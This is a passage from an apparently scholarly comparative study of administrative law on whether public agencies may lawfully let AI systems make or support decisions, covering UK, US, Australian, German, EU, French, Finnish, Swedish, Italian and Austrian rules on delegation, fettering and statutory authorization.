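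Lord Kerr rejected the view that Carltona applies unless a statute expressly excludes it. Landmark Chambers warned in *The Gerry Adams judgment* that departments that had assumed this might need to reconsider. Parliament tried to reverse the Adams ruling in 2023, but Northern Ireland Secretary Hilary Benn acknowledged in a written answer, *Terrorism* (2025), that the Northern Ireland courts had ruled against the attempt. In November 2025 the government told the UK Parliament, in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), that the Adams ruling was wrong and that new clauses would treat a junior minister's custody order as having always been the Secretary of State's. By early December 2026 the bill had reached only its second reading in the House of Lords, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

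These clauses cover only custody orders, so *Adams* would still guide how courts read other Acts. A department that wants software to decide must expect a court to examine the Act's wording, the gravity of the decision and the number of cases. In *Adams*, those considerations meant that even another minister could not make the decision.

### A tool, a subordinate or an outsider?

None of these rules mentions software, so the legal result depends on what a court takes an AI system to resemble.

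| The system counts as | Consequence in the US | Consequence in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The official who uses it decides, and no power has moved | The same, if the official properly considers the case |
| A subordinate | Courts presume that the agency may use it | Lawful if Carltona extends to machines and the Act does not require a personal decision |
| An outside party | Unlawful without permission from Congress, unless it only supplies facts or advice | Outside Carltona, so the department needs a statute or an official who takes the final decision |

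The first comparison suits agencies best. A 2017 post on the Oxford Law Blogs defended it, likening machine learning to the weights and measures officials have always relied on. The comparison holds for a program that adds up what a claimant is owed, because an official could do the sum by hand and the law allows only one answer. It holds less well for use A in the imaginary benefits agency, because whoever or whatever summarizes a medical file has to choose what to leave out.

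The comparison with a calculator fits Use C, in which the system refuses claims by itself, even less well. A calculator has a user, but no official is using the system when it refuses a particular claim. The agency might reply that the official who switched it on used it for every claim at once. That is coherent, but it means the official made a single decision in advance about thousands of people whose circumstances nobody had yet seen. If the Act gives the official a discretion to exercise case by case, this reply avoids the delegation problem but creates a fettering problem.

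One British case, *R v Skinner*, concerns a machine. The Road Safety Act 1967 provided for breath tests with devices of a type that the Secretary of State had approved. The Court of Appeal held that the Secretary of State did not have to approve the device personally, even though its accuracy mattered to every motorist. The case is good authority for letting an internal body choose among models. But Parliament had already provided for a machine and fixed what it was to measure, which it has not done in a benefits Act that never mentions machines.

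The case for treating a system as a subordinate is stronger than lawyers usually admit. The agency instructs the system and can correct it. Agencies also usually automate because they have so many cases to decide, the same consideration that persuaded Lord Greene. Williams's worry about blurred responsibility hardly arises if an agency runs its own software under its own name.

*Carltona* depends on responsible officials. Judges applying it have referred to suitable seniority and proper qualifications, but a model has no grade and owes no duties of office. Copies of one model may also fill several posts that the law was meant to keep separate. If the same system refuses a claim and then reconsiders it, the claimant gets no independent second opinion, and the agency has removed a safeguard in much the way that *Bourgass* forbids.

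A system looks most like an outside party when a vendor trains, hosts and updates it. Suppose the supplier of use C installs a new version. The old version refused claimants who could walk fifty metres on their good days, and the new one accepts them. This is policy drift. Nobody at the agency chose the change, and nobody at the supplier may have intended to make policy on disability.

Butler gives an example of dependence on an outside company's technology. In 2014 the Home Office asked the provider of an English-language test to identify cheating among student visa applicants. The company's voice-recognition algorithm flagged 97% of 58,000 results, and the Home Office relied on the findings to withdraw thousands of visas. Formally, the company only supplied evidence, but its evidence determined the outcome of many cases.

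Even so, the state commissions in *U.S. Telecom* knew they were ruling on particular markets, whereas a vendor may never learn that a given claim exists. It also would not make sense to count every software update as subdelegation. The classification can also change while the claimant's treatment stays the same. If the agency copies a downloadable model onto its own servers and stops all updates, the outsider's role shrinks, but the model still refuses the same people for the same reasons. The agency gains control over later changes, which matters legally but does not show that the agency could let a model decide in the first place.

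One AI system can resemble a machine, a subordinate and an outsider at once. It may calculate a payment as a tool does, assess a medical condition as a junior official would, and change its behaviour when an outside company updates it. A court would do better to ask, for each task, what choice the Act leaves open, who made that choice, and whether the agency could have chosen differently, than to classify the whole system.

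### Whether a public body has the power at all

In *AI and Public Law*, a November 2025 speech to government lawyers, Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, declined to fit automated systems into the existing categories. He warned the lawyers not to assume that a machine can exercise a minister's authority as officials can under *Carltona*, or that a statute allowing delegation to a person also allows delegation to software.

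In his view, the first question for a public body is whether it has the legal power "to make decisions in this way at all". This may matter little if an official actively decides with AI's help, but it becomes serious if the official only supervises the system and takes no part in individual cases, because the nature of the decision may then have changed.

British courts treat an Act as "always speaking", so they can apply its words to things unknown when Parliament passed it, and Sales did not say that a statute's silence forbids automation. He thought Parliament was best placed to say where automation is inappropriate but doubted that it would find the time, which leaves the courts to decide case by case. He identified what lawyers cannot take for granted, and so warned departments that automating under a general power carries legal risk. He did not predict how a judge would rule, and his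 lecture does not bind any court.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (2019), Will Bateman argues that public law assumes a human decision-maker with political and social responsibility, who can understand complex legal texts, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons. Until automated systems meet those standards, he thinks lawyers should doubt that statutory powers can be automated.

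An objection based on capacity is weaker than it was in 2019, because language models can now apply statutes to untidy facts. They also produce fluent reasons, though these may not describe how the model reached its answer. His assumption about responsibility does not depend on capability, so a better model does not help satisfy it. This assumption is also the closest to the reasoning in *Carltona*.

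Butler makes nearly the opposite complaint, that British law already allows too much. Courts ask whether the right official took the "final decision". In *New College London* (2013), the Supreme Court considered confirmations that colleges issued to foreign students, which were strong evidence in favour of a visa. It found no unlawful delegation because immigration officers made the final decision and refused a significant number of applicants. On that reasoning, a risk score or a recommended refusal is lawful if an official still makes the decision, however much the score influenced it.

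Courts also tend to treat a power as either wholly delegable or not delegable at all. Because no minister can decide every claim, courts conclude that officials may make every decision, including the few large ones that a minister could easily make in person. In use B, someone must decide how many innocent claimants the agency will investigate to catch one more fraud. A developer or junior manager may set that ratio while tuning the model, and the law on delegation does not address this. Even if a minister personally set every parameter of use C, the department would still need authority for the machine to issue the final refusal.

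Butler finds a better approach in *Noon v Matthews* (2014). The Conservators of the River Cam had left prosecutions under their by-laws to a river manager. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the prosecution policy themselves, but that the manager could then decide individual cases within it. Applied to AI, this approach would keep the important design choices with a senior and accountable person, and might allow the system to handle individual cases, including making the final decision.

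Butler does not expect judges to determine unaided which design choices officials must keep, and he suggests that legislation may have to identify them. Judges have been reluctant to let the seriousness of a decision determine who must take it, and one called such a test "impossibly vague". Higher courts have not adopted the distinction in *Noon*, and a statute will seldom show where policy ends and operation begins.

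Together, the two accounts suggest that a cautious department has an incentive to add an official to approve a system's output, whether or not the official improves any decision. Sales's doubts mainly concern systems that decide without a person, while the permissiveness that Butler criticises protects systems in which a person gives final approval.

### A letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine what must happen before an agency has made a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. An officer in Hobart discussed the debt with both men, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The officer never read the letter that the computer produced.

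In the letter, dated 8 December 2014, the tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive and could not use it again.

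All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter offered to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked authority to waive so much. The majority conceded the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen often.

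Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because automated systems already made decisions in bulk for several Australian departments. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. An officer with authority had dealt with the request and had a letter sent in the Deputy Commissioner's name. If the agency could disown the letter by pointing to what the officer had privately meant, nobody could rely on official correspondence, and the bank might suffer as well as the taxpayer.

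The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so *Pintarich* stands. But it may not apply widely. The computer filled in a form letter and did not assess the request, and the majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. If a court did apply that description to use C, the system's refusals might not be decisions, because they would lack the necessary mental process. Claimants could then argue that their claims were still undecided, and the agency could disown any award it came to regret.

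Kerr's approach avoids that result and fits the New Zealand ruling in *Yorston*, which treated a machine's errors as reviewable exercises of public power. But neither settles whether the agency had the power to automate.

### Statutes that put the computer in

A legislature can remove most of these difficulties with a short provision. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions under specified parts of migration law. It treats the program's decisions as the minister's own, so nobody has to look for a human mental process. A companion section lets the minister replace a malfunctioning program's decision, but only with one more favourable to the applicant, and a similar rule would have helped Pintarich.

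Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 ties the computer to an officer who is responsible for its operation, rather than to the minister as the Australian section does. Parliament listed the computer alongside an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority, which suggests that the drafters did not regard the machine as just another official under Carltona, or at least did not want to depend on that argument.

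Both provisions address only who may decide. Daly questions how useful they are, since the decision-maker must still comply with the other principles of administrative law. For example, a program acting under section 495A can still apply the wrong legal test or ignore relevant evidence.

### How decision support turns into delegation

An official may approve a decision that a subordinate, an outsider or a machine has in effect made. The main British safeguard against this is the rule against fettering, which requires anyone with a discretion to remain willing to use it in each case. A public body may adopt a policy and normally follow it, but it must not refuse to listen to a person who has something new to say.

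*Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) shows how a policy can hand a decision to someone else. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister was entitled to have a policy and to ask a colleague's opinion, but the court held a refusal under it unlawful because the policy excluded every other consideration and so let the agriculture minister decide. An instruction to refuse every claim that a model scores above 80 would have the same defect if the Act gave officials discretion over those claims.

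Two older cases about cinemas show that the difference between a lawful arrangement and an unlawful one may be small. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films certified by the industry's own board of censors. The court held that the council had handed its power to a body with no legal authority. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, the court upheld a similar condition because the council could itself permit an uncertified film.

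Sales applied the same thinking to AI, suggesting that use of a system could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight of the decision, has the authority and competence to change it, and has considered all the relevant data. If nobody with the discretion oversees the system, its use may be unlawful. He also valued the consistency of automation, since people in the same position can fairly expect the same treatment. The risk of fettering is therefore small where the law fixes the answer, as it does for a flat-rate payment, and large where officials must allow for exceptions.

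An agency can fail Sales's test without deciding to automate. Suppose use B expands until the model recommends refusals as well as investigations. If an official must clear 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The official may see the score but not the medical letters, and may need a manager's permission to reject a recommendation. Each arrangement looks like ordinary office management, but together they mean the official signs decisions without making them. Use A can have the same result if officials stop opening the file and the summary omits a letter that would have changed the outcome.

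American law also prohibits rubber-stamping, but a challenger has to choose the right rule. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's approval as enough to make a private company's role constitutional. *U.S. Telecom* concerns what an agency's statute allows, so an approval that satisfies the Constitution may still breach that statute.

It is hard to prove whether officials are exercising independent judgment. Frequent decisions to overrule the system are good evidence that they are, as the refusals were in *New College London*. Officials who almost never overrule it may be deferring to it, or the system may simply be right. The useful evidence is about working conditions, including how much time officials have, which documents they see on screen and what happens to those who disagree with the system. The agency holds nearly all of this evidence. Sales suggested that where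 there are signs of a systemic fault, courts might require the authority to explain how the system works instead of leaving the claimant to find out.

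## Countries that require a law before decisions are automated

Several European countries require a legal provision that permits automation before software decides anyone's case. They try to settle the question early because an agency has often been using the software for years by the time a court considers whether an old statute allows it. The reasoning behind the requirement is most developed in Germany, where it grew out of disputes about a prison, a school subject and a nuclear reactor.

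### The essentiality doctrine

German lawyers once held that the state needed a statute to interfere with a citizen's freedom or property, but could run its own institutions by internal rules. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this view in 1972, in a case about a prison that had stopped a prisoner's letter under its own regulations. The court held that prisoners keep their fundamental rights and that officials may restrict those rights only on the basis of a statute. In 1977 it took a similar approach to sex education in state schools. A parliament had to settle the main questions because the subject closely affects the rights of parents and children, even though a lesson doesn't take anything from them as a fine does.

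The essentiality doctrine generalises from such cases: the legislature itself must settle matters essential to fundamental rights. The more heavily a measure affects those rights, the more detailed the statute must be. Political controversy alone carries little weight, unlike under the American major questions doctrine.

The Constitutional Court applied the doctrine to a new technology in 1978. The Atomic Energy Act let officials license nuclear plants but did not mention fast breeder reactors, and a lower court doubted that its general wording could cover the one being built at Kalkar. The Constitutional Court agreed that the choice for or against nuclear power was essential, but found that Parliament had already made it. It also accepted the Act's open-ended safety standard, the current state of science and technology, because a fixed rule would soon have protected people less well. But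 it warned that if developments nobody could foresee undermined the basis of such a choice, the constitution might oblige the legislature to reconsider it.

An agency could cite *Kalkar* for the view that a general power to decide claims covers decisions by software. A claimant could answer that Parliament had at least chosen nuclear power, but had never chosen to let software refuse claims when it passed an old benefits Act. The doctrine alone does not resolve that dispute, since judges must still decide what is essential, but German legislation resolved part of it in 2017.

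### Section 35a, condition by condition

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act governs most of the work of federal authorities outside tax and social benefits. Under section 35a, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act (a binding ruling on a particular case, such as a permit or a refusal) entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision allows this and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

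Under the first condition, section 35a does not permit automation on its own. An agency also needs a provision in the law of its own field that allows full automation there. That provision can be in an Act or in regulations that a minister makes under an Act, but not in internal guidance. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a chapter of a comparative study, cite the parliamentary report on the bill to explain that the condition is meant to have the legislature, not the administration, identify the procedures suitable for automation. The legislature has identified few so far. The practical examples they give are broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration.

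The second condition excludes discretion, meaning a choice the law leaves to the authority about whether or how to act. An officer who may waive interest on a tax debt, as in *Pintarich*, has such discretion. The condition also excludes a margin of judgment, which exists where the law uses a vague standard and courts largely accept the authority's application of it, as they do with examination marks.

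These exclusions leave cases with one legally correct answer, which a court can check in full. Some of these cases are still hard. A decision may depend, for example, on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Courts review that question fully, so the authority has no margin of judgment in the German sense. Some scholars would still exclude such cases from automation, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that reading in the legislative history. A power that looks discretionary may also become suitable for automation if the circumstances leave only one lawful choice. Internal guidelines that bind officials to a particular use of their discretion are a borderline case. If such guidelines were enough, an agency could remove the condition itself by writing a rigid guideline, and then automate any discretionary decision.

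Ignoring section 35a has mild legal consequences. Scholars mostly treat the lack of a permitting provision as a procedural error, which makes the decision unlawful but not void. A court may disregard such an error if it plainly made no difference to the result. A claimant may therefore gain nothing by objecting to the missing provision if the law allowed only one answer and the system produced it. Automated discretionary decisions are more open to challenge because they are also defective in substance and may be void. Section 35a cautions the legislature but does not bind it, since the Administrative Procedure Act gives way to more specific laws and a later statute can permit what the section excludes.

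A disability agency like the imaginary one with uses A to D would not come under section 35a. German social benefits have their own procedural code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and does not require a second provision. The tax code has a similar rule for assessments. A risk management system picks out unusual returns for officials to check, staff select others at random, and taxpayers can ask for a human by filling in a special section of the return. Whether the benefits code allows use C would depend on whether a claim's reliance on medical letters is a reason for an official to look at it. It probably is in many cases, but the agency makes that judgment first.

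Section 35a does not cover decision support. The original Act of 1976 already referred to decisions made with the help of automatic equipment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no strong legal barrier to such systems, which German authorities use in many fields. Uses A and B would therefore need no special provision under section 35a. However, if the fraud ranking in use B combined enough personal data, constitutional requirements would apply directly to the agency.

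### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

The German state of Hesse passed a law letting its police analyse data on a platform supplied by the American company Palantir, and Hamburg passed a similar law. The Hessian platform connects separate police databases so that officers can look for links between people, places and events. Officers decide what to do, so the platform is decision support. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the central provisions of both laws were unconstitutional.

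Both states therefore had a statute that named the practice, the strongest form of legislative authorization, and still lost. The provisions let police analyse stored data in justified individual cases to prevent certain serious crimes. But they lacked an adequate threshold, because police could start an analysis without a sufficiently specific danger, and they set hardly any limit on the data or methods. A search might include people who had only witnessed or reported a crime.

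The court reasoned that combining records can produce new knowledge about a person, and so interferes with the right to control one's own data separately from the original collection. How serious the interference is depends on what data the police may use and how they may analyse it. Legislators can allow a powerful tool only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only when a sufficiently specific danger exists. Alternatively, they can limit the data and methods by statute and accept a lower threshold for using the tool. The court considered that self-learning systems need particular safeguards because they may depart from what people originally programmed and become hard to check.

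The judgment also requires the legislature itself to set the essential limits on data and methods. The legislature may leave technical and organisational detail to the police, but it must then ensure that they set out the governing criteria in general form, document them reliably and publish them. Few courts have described in such detail what a framework statute on AI should contain. An internal body still has a role under this scheme, but it can no longer work in private. British police, by contrast, have used live facial recognition without a statute written for it.

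The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately. It let Hesse's provision, which police used thousands of times a year, remain in force under restrictions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The court did not require legislators to choose or inspect the software, and Hesse could keep its platform if it passed a better law.

The ruling would apply to a benefits agency only by analogy. Ranking claims for fraud is usually less intrusive than secret police analysis, so the agency could expect a lower threshold and a less detailed statute. But more intrusive analysis would still face stricter requirements, and adding bank records and social media posts to the model would make it more intrusive even if the agency automated no decisions.

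### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in della Cananea, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*). Two of the three exceptions, contract and explicit consent, rarely suit an authority that is refusing someone a benefit. The third, Article 22(2)(b), allows such a decision if EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.

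An EU agency with a use C therefore needs legal authorization when the decision concerns an individual's personal data. Under the GDPR's preamble, that authorization does not have to be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one. A minister's regulation might therefore satisfy Article 22 but fail under the essentiality doctrine. Article 22 does not cover use D, because rewriting general guidance is not a decision about an individual.

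The word "solely" seems to let agencies avoid the requirement by involving an official in the decision, as the UK's Article 22C does. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will pay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to a customer with a poor SCHUFA score. When the customer asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

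The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, having made no decision. The case involved two private companies, but Article 22 also applies to public bodies. If a contractor scores claims and officials nearly always follow the score, the scoring may need legal authorization even though an official signs each refusal.

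Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that the court has replaced an objective test with an uncertain one. It is fairly easy to establish whether a human took part, but it may be very hard to prove whether a score strongly influenced that person. The objection is fair as far as evidence goes, but the old test was easy to apply partly because it was easy to satisfy, and showing that an official had signed proved very little.

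### French limits on software that revises its own rules

In 2018, the French Parliament amended the data protection Act to give authorities a general permission to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the change before the Constitutional Council, arguing that an authority using self-learning software gives up its power of judgment and lets the software set the rules. English and American lawyers make a similar objection about delegation.

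In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the permission on the footing that the authority itself defines the rules and criteria in advance. It relied on several safeguards:

- The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If secrecy prevents the explanation, the algorithm cannot be the only basis for the decision.
- A person can ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone when it does so.
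- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, which includes data about health.

The last safeguard would rule out use C for disability claims, however good the system was.

The Council then added its own requirement that the authority have enough command of the system, and of changes to it, to explain to the person clearly and in detail how the system processed the case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

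This prohibition affects current language models less directly. A supplier normally finishes training a model before releasing it, so the model does not rewrite its rules while it decides claims. The prohibition would apply more naturally if the agency installed the supplier's next version without checking what had changed. The duty to explain each case in detail is harder to meet with an opaque model, even if the agency has tested it thoroughly.

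### Finland legalises what its agencies were already doing

Finland's constitution requires every exercise of public power to be based on an Act, and makes officials personally accountable for their official actions. The Tax Administration and the social security agency nonetheless issued automated decisions for years before a law authorized the practice, assuming they could because no law forbade it.

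In 2018, while examining a bill on migration data, the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which reviews bills against the constitution, noticed that the general administrative statutes did not resolve questions raised by automated decisions. The same year, the parliamentary ombudsman's office opened an inquiry into tax automation. In November 2019, the office found that this automation had no proper legal basis and did not meet the constitutional requirements of good administration and legal protection. It was also unclear which official was responsible for errors in automated decisions.

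The government responded with a bill, which the committee reviewed in *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (Grundlagsutskottet, 2022), the Swedish text of its opinion. By then, the Tax Administration was issuing at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, about five million of them ordinary income tax assessments. The social security agency was issuing some 200,000 on basic unemployment allowance alone.

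The committee did not object to automation itself, but it repeated its earlier position that the GDPR was not a sufficient basis for it, given Finland's own constitutional rules on good administration. The law must set out the grounds on which an authority may decide automatically, and automation is unsuitable where the decision-maker has wide discretion. The committee also found a weakness in the bill's wording, which allowed automation where the agency had judged in advance that a case needed no individual consideration. A decision would then be lawful because the agency had made that assessment, even if the assessment was wrong. The committee pointed out that the duty to act proportionately can require attention to the circumstances even where the rule looks very clear.

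Grundlagsutskottet criticized the companion bill on information management more harshly. The bill described legal decisions in the language of production processes and required documentation of each system without defining what it should contain. The committee refused to let the bill through the ordinary legislative procedure until Parliament clarified it, partly because unclear rules would leave officials unsure what they were accountable for.

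The resulting provisions have applied since 1 May 2023. An agency may automate a decision only under processing rules that people have drawn up beforehand from the applicable law. This requirement excludes machine learning. Either the case must need no individual consideration, or an official must already have dealt with the parts that do. The agency must tell the person that the decision was automated. The person must normally be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, and under the general law a human handles that request. Parliament later relaxed the requirement for human handling in tax and customs, where agencies may automate the answers to some objections.

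Before using the system, the agency must also adopt a formal decision to deploy it, recording the legal grounds and who is responsible for what. Under this framework statute, Finland's Parliament has set the class of cases and the conditions, and each agency makes its own deployment decision within them, on a record that others can inspect. Agencies still have to judge in advance which cases are routine, so the statute reduces the difficulty the committee identified but doesn't remove it.

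Finland's experience suggests that a constitutional requirement is not enough to ensure that a law comes before automation. The requirement was in force throughout, but the agencies issued millions of automated decisions without such a law. By the time Parliament voted, refusing would have meant finding officials to assess millions of tax returns by hand. The ombudsman and the committee obtained new conditions, but they could not restore the choice legislators would have had at the beginning.

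### Sweden's one line and Italy's two stages

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows authorities to make decisions automatically, as well as through one official or several acting together. The Act does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation or require a further provision for each field, so protection depends on its ordinary rules on hearing people, giving reasons and allowing appeals.

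The Swedish provision resolves the doubt about whether a decision needs a human mind, so agencies have no reason to disguise automation. But the legislators who voted for it did not approve any particular use, and it covers both parking permits and disability claims. It resembles section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 but applies to nearly the whole administration. Municipal committees could still delegate decisions only to their members or employees, which ruled out software, so the Swedish Parliament had to give local government a separate power in 2022.

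Italian judges worked out a position without a statutory rule. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) recount in *Italy* that Parliament had once provided for automated systems in public decisions, but a 2016 reform repealed the rule. The question then reached the courts after an algorithm assigned teachers to schools in a mass recruitment. A regional court in Rome ruled that no algorithm could provide the guarantees of a proper procedure. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed in April 2019. It held that a computer may sort large numbers of applications by rules that humans have laid down if the procedure is standardised and involves no discretion, and that the constitutional principle of good administration supports this.

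In December 2019, in judgment 8472, the same court described the algorithm as a way of organising the work and a tool of investigation. This supports the argument that an authority may automate its internal steps without a special law, because it has the autonomy to organise itself. That autonomy does not extend to the final decision, which changes a citizen's legal position. The court therefore required an official who can check the automated result and confirm or reject it, which Italian lawyers call the principle of non-exclusivity. It also required transparency about the algorithm's logic and protection against discrimination.

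The two stages match the difference between buying software and deciding cases with it well. They are less helpful when an internal step largely determines the outcome, as a fraud score may, so the Italian distinction needs to be supplemented by something like the SCHUFA ruling.

Italy's parliament wrote non-exclusivity, the rule that AI may not take the final decision, into statute in September 2025. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 broadly invites public administrations to use AI to make their work faster and better. They must ensure that people know how the AI works and that its use is traceable. AI may only support the administration's activity, and a person must keep the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the result. Public procurement law is more permissive, and Galetta and D'Ancona read it as allowing AI even where the authority has discretion.

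### How common the requirement is

The chapters on Germany and Italy belong to a comparison of eleven legal systems that the Italian Journal of Public Law published in 2026. In *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, Ferrari Zumbini (2026) summarizes the comparison and finds that most of the eleven have no general legal basis for automation in their constitution or their law on administrative procedure. She names Italy and the EU as the exceptions. Della Cananea similarly finds that governments overwhelmingly rely on non-binding guidance.

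Austria, Germany and the UK lack a general legal basis for automating decisions. In Austria and Germany, an agency therefore usually needs a specific law, while in the UK it may go ahead unless some rule stops it.

| Jurisdiction | Position according to Ferrari Zumbini |
|---|---|
| Austria | An authorised person must approve each written decision, so full automation needs a specific law, which exists for tax |
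| Estonia | Laws on particular sectors grant permission, and cover nearly all of them |
| Netherlands | Some sectors have their own rules, and otherwise each authority may choose to use algorithms in support of its tasks |
| Spain | A statute of 2015 defines fully automated administrative action, and the region of Aragon forbids it where the criteria are subjective |
| United Kingdom | Use of AI is presumed lawful if it breaks no other rule |
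| United States | No general statute exists, and presidential orders and budget-office memoranda direct the agencies |
| China | No statute expressly permits or forbids it, and lawyers generally think that authorities may automate in part |

Some of the classifications are open to argument. The EU counts as an exception only if its AI Act is read as a legal basis for EU institutions to use AI. That Act mainly regulates the safety of systems, and its preamble states that listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. The French permission of 2018 is quite general, but it sits in data protection law, where a search of administrative procedure codes would miss it. Lord Sales's doubts make the British presumption less secure than it appears in the table. Finland and Sweden were not among the eleven. Even so, a strict demand for prior legislation is clearly a minority position, strongest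 in the German-speaking countries.

Austria's procedure Act requires a human to approve an authority's decisions, so in 2026 the government introduced a bill to provide a legal basis for fully automated written decisions, according to the bill's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*), published by the Austrian Parliament. During the consultation, *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026), a submission for the digital rights group epicenter.works, welcomed the idea of a framework and observed that the administration was already using AI. Germany may loosen its rule too. Its cabinet adopted the *Modernisierungsagenda* (Bundesregierung, 2025) in October 2025, and the industry association Bitkom reports that the programme includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts.

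### The incentive to add a signature

A law that applies only when no human takes part in a decision gives public bodies more reason to have an official approve whatever the system produces, an incentive that already exists in British law. The requirement could then lead to the outcome its supporters most want to prevent, in which claimants lose the protections that apply to full automation and the legislature never votes on the system.

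German experience gives the objection some support. Full automation is rare there while decision support is widespread, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute the rarity partly to the restrictive law. They also warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, may lead officials to stop using the discretion the law gives them. But Ferrari Zumbini regards slow digitisation as the main obstacle in Germany, and an authority that still works on paper has no automated process for an official's signature to disguise. Low use of full automation also does not show how many officials sign without thinking. In Finland, where the law was unclear, the agencies automated decisions without requiring officials to sign them.

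Courts can also examine whether the official who signed a decision actually made it. Under German law, a decision is unlawful if the official had discretion and failed to exercise it, much as rubber-stamping may be unlawful delegation in the UK and the US. After SCHUFA, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply even if an official signed the decision. In both cases, it is difficult to prove what the official did.

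The wording of the law can reduce the incentive to pretend that an official made the decision. The Bavarian digital Act of 2022 drops the conditions in section 35a, so an agency gains little by pretending. The Act requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly, and to offer people non-digital advice and a hearing when a procedure is fully automated. The Finnish arrangement also uses people where they are needed, because an official settles the part of a case that requires judgment and the machine completes the rest. Italy's Law 132 is more open to the objection, because it requires a responsible person for every measure prepared with AI, including routine ones where that person has nothing to add. That person may bear full responsibility for an error that nobody in the same position could have found.

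The objection is therefore strongest against laws that depend on whether an official was present. It is much weaker against the approach in the Hesse case, where the need for a detailed statute depended on how the analysis affected people, and adding an officer made no difference. Few legislatures have followed that approach outside policing. Finland's 2023 law covers only the final decision. The Finnish committee noticed that agencies also use automation to investigate cases and to select them by profiling, and it asked Parliament to consider whether those stages needed general rules.

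## Which institution is best placed to decide

Austria, Finland and Germany require a law before public bodies can automate some decisions, which assumes that legislators should settle part of the question. Whether that is wise depends on how well legislators would do this compared with committees, ministers or judges. Lawyers call this a question of institutional competence, meaning how well a body's knowledge, procedure and accountability suit it to a kind of decision.

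### Comparing institutions as they are

The idea of institutional competence took its best-known form in teaching materials that Henry Hart and Albert Sacks distributed at Harvard Law School in 1958. According to Kennedy's *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* (2022), they used a scheme of "institutional competences" to explain the apparent anomaly of unelected judges making law in a democracy. This is less anomalous if judges do some things better than elected legislators. Kennedy notes that Hart and Sacks also analysed private decision-makers in the same way as agencies and legislatures. Their approach therefore applies to a company's committee as well as a government department's.

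Their contemporary Lon Fuller asked which tasks courts do badly. In a court, the people affected take part by presenting proofs and arguments, and the judge must answer with reasons. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that this process stops working when a task is "polycentric", meaning that each part of the decision affects all the others. His example was a Mrs Timken, who left a mixed collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. The museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so lawyers have no single issue to argue about. He compared such tasks to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand shifts the tension everywhere, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern.

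Fuller thought that almost every case raises this problem to some degree. A court may find a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are no different, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and the construction might kill more people than the underpasses would save.

In the imaginary benefits agency, a judge can decide whether officials wrongly stopped one claimant's payments. The fraud score at which an investigation starts (use B) is polycentric, because lowering it brings in more claimants, lengthens the wait for everyone under investigation and takes staff away from new claims. Fuller thought only contract and direction by a manager suited such problems, which favours an internal body over a court. But he also observed that people demand a kind of rationality from a judge that they don't demand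 from an election. A vote settles a matter by wide support, which suits a question on which reasonable people will go on disagreeing, such as whether a machine may refuse a disabled person money.

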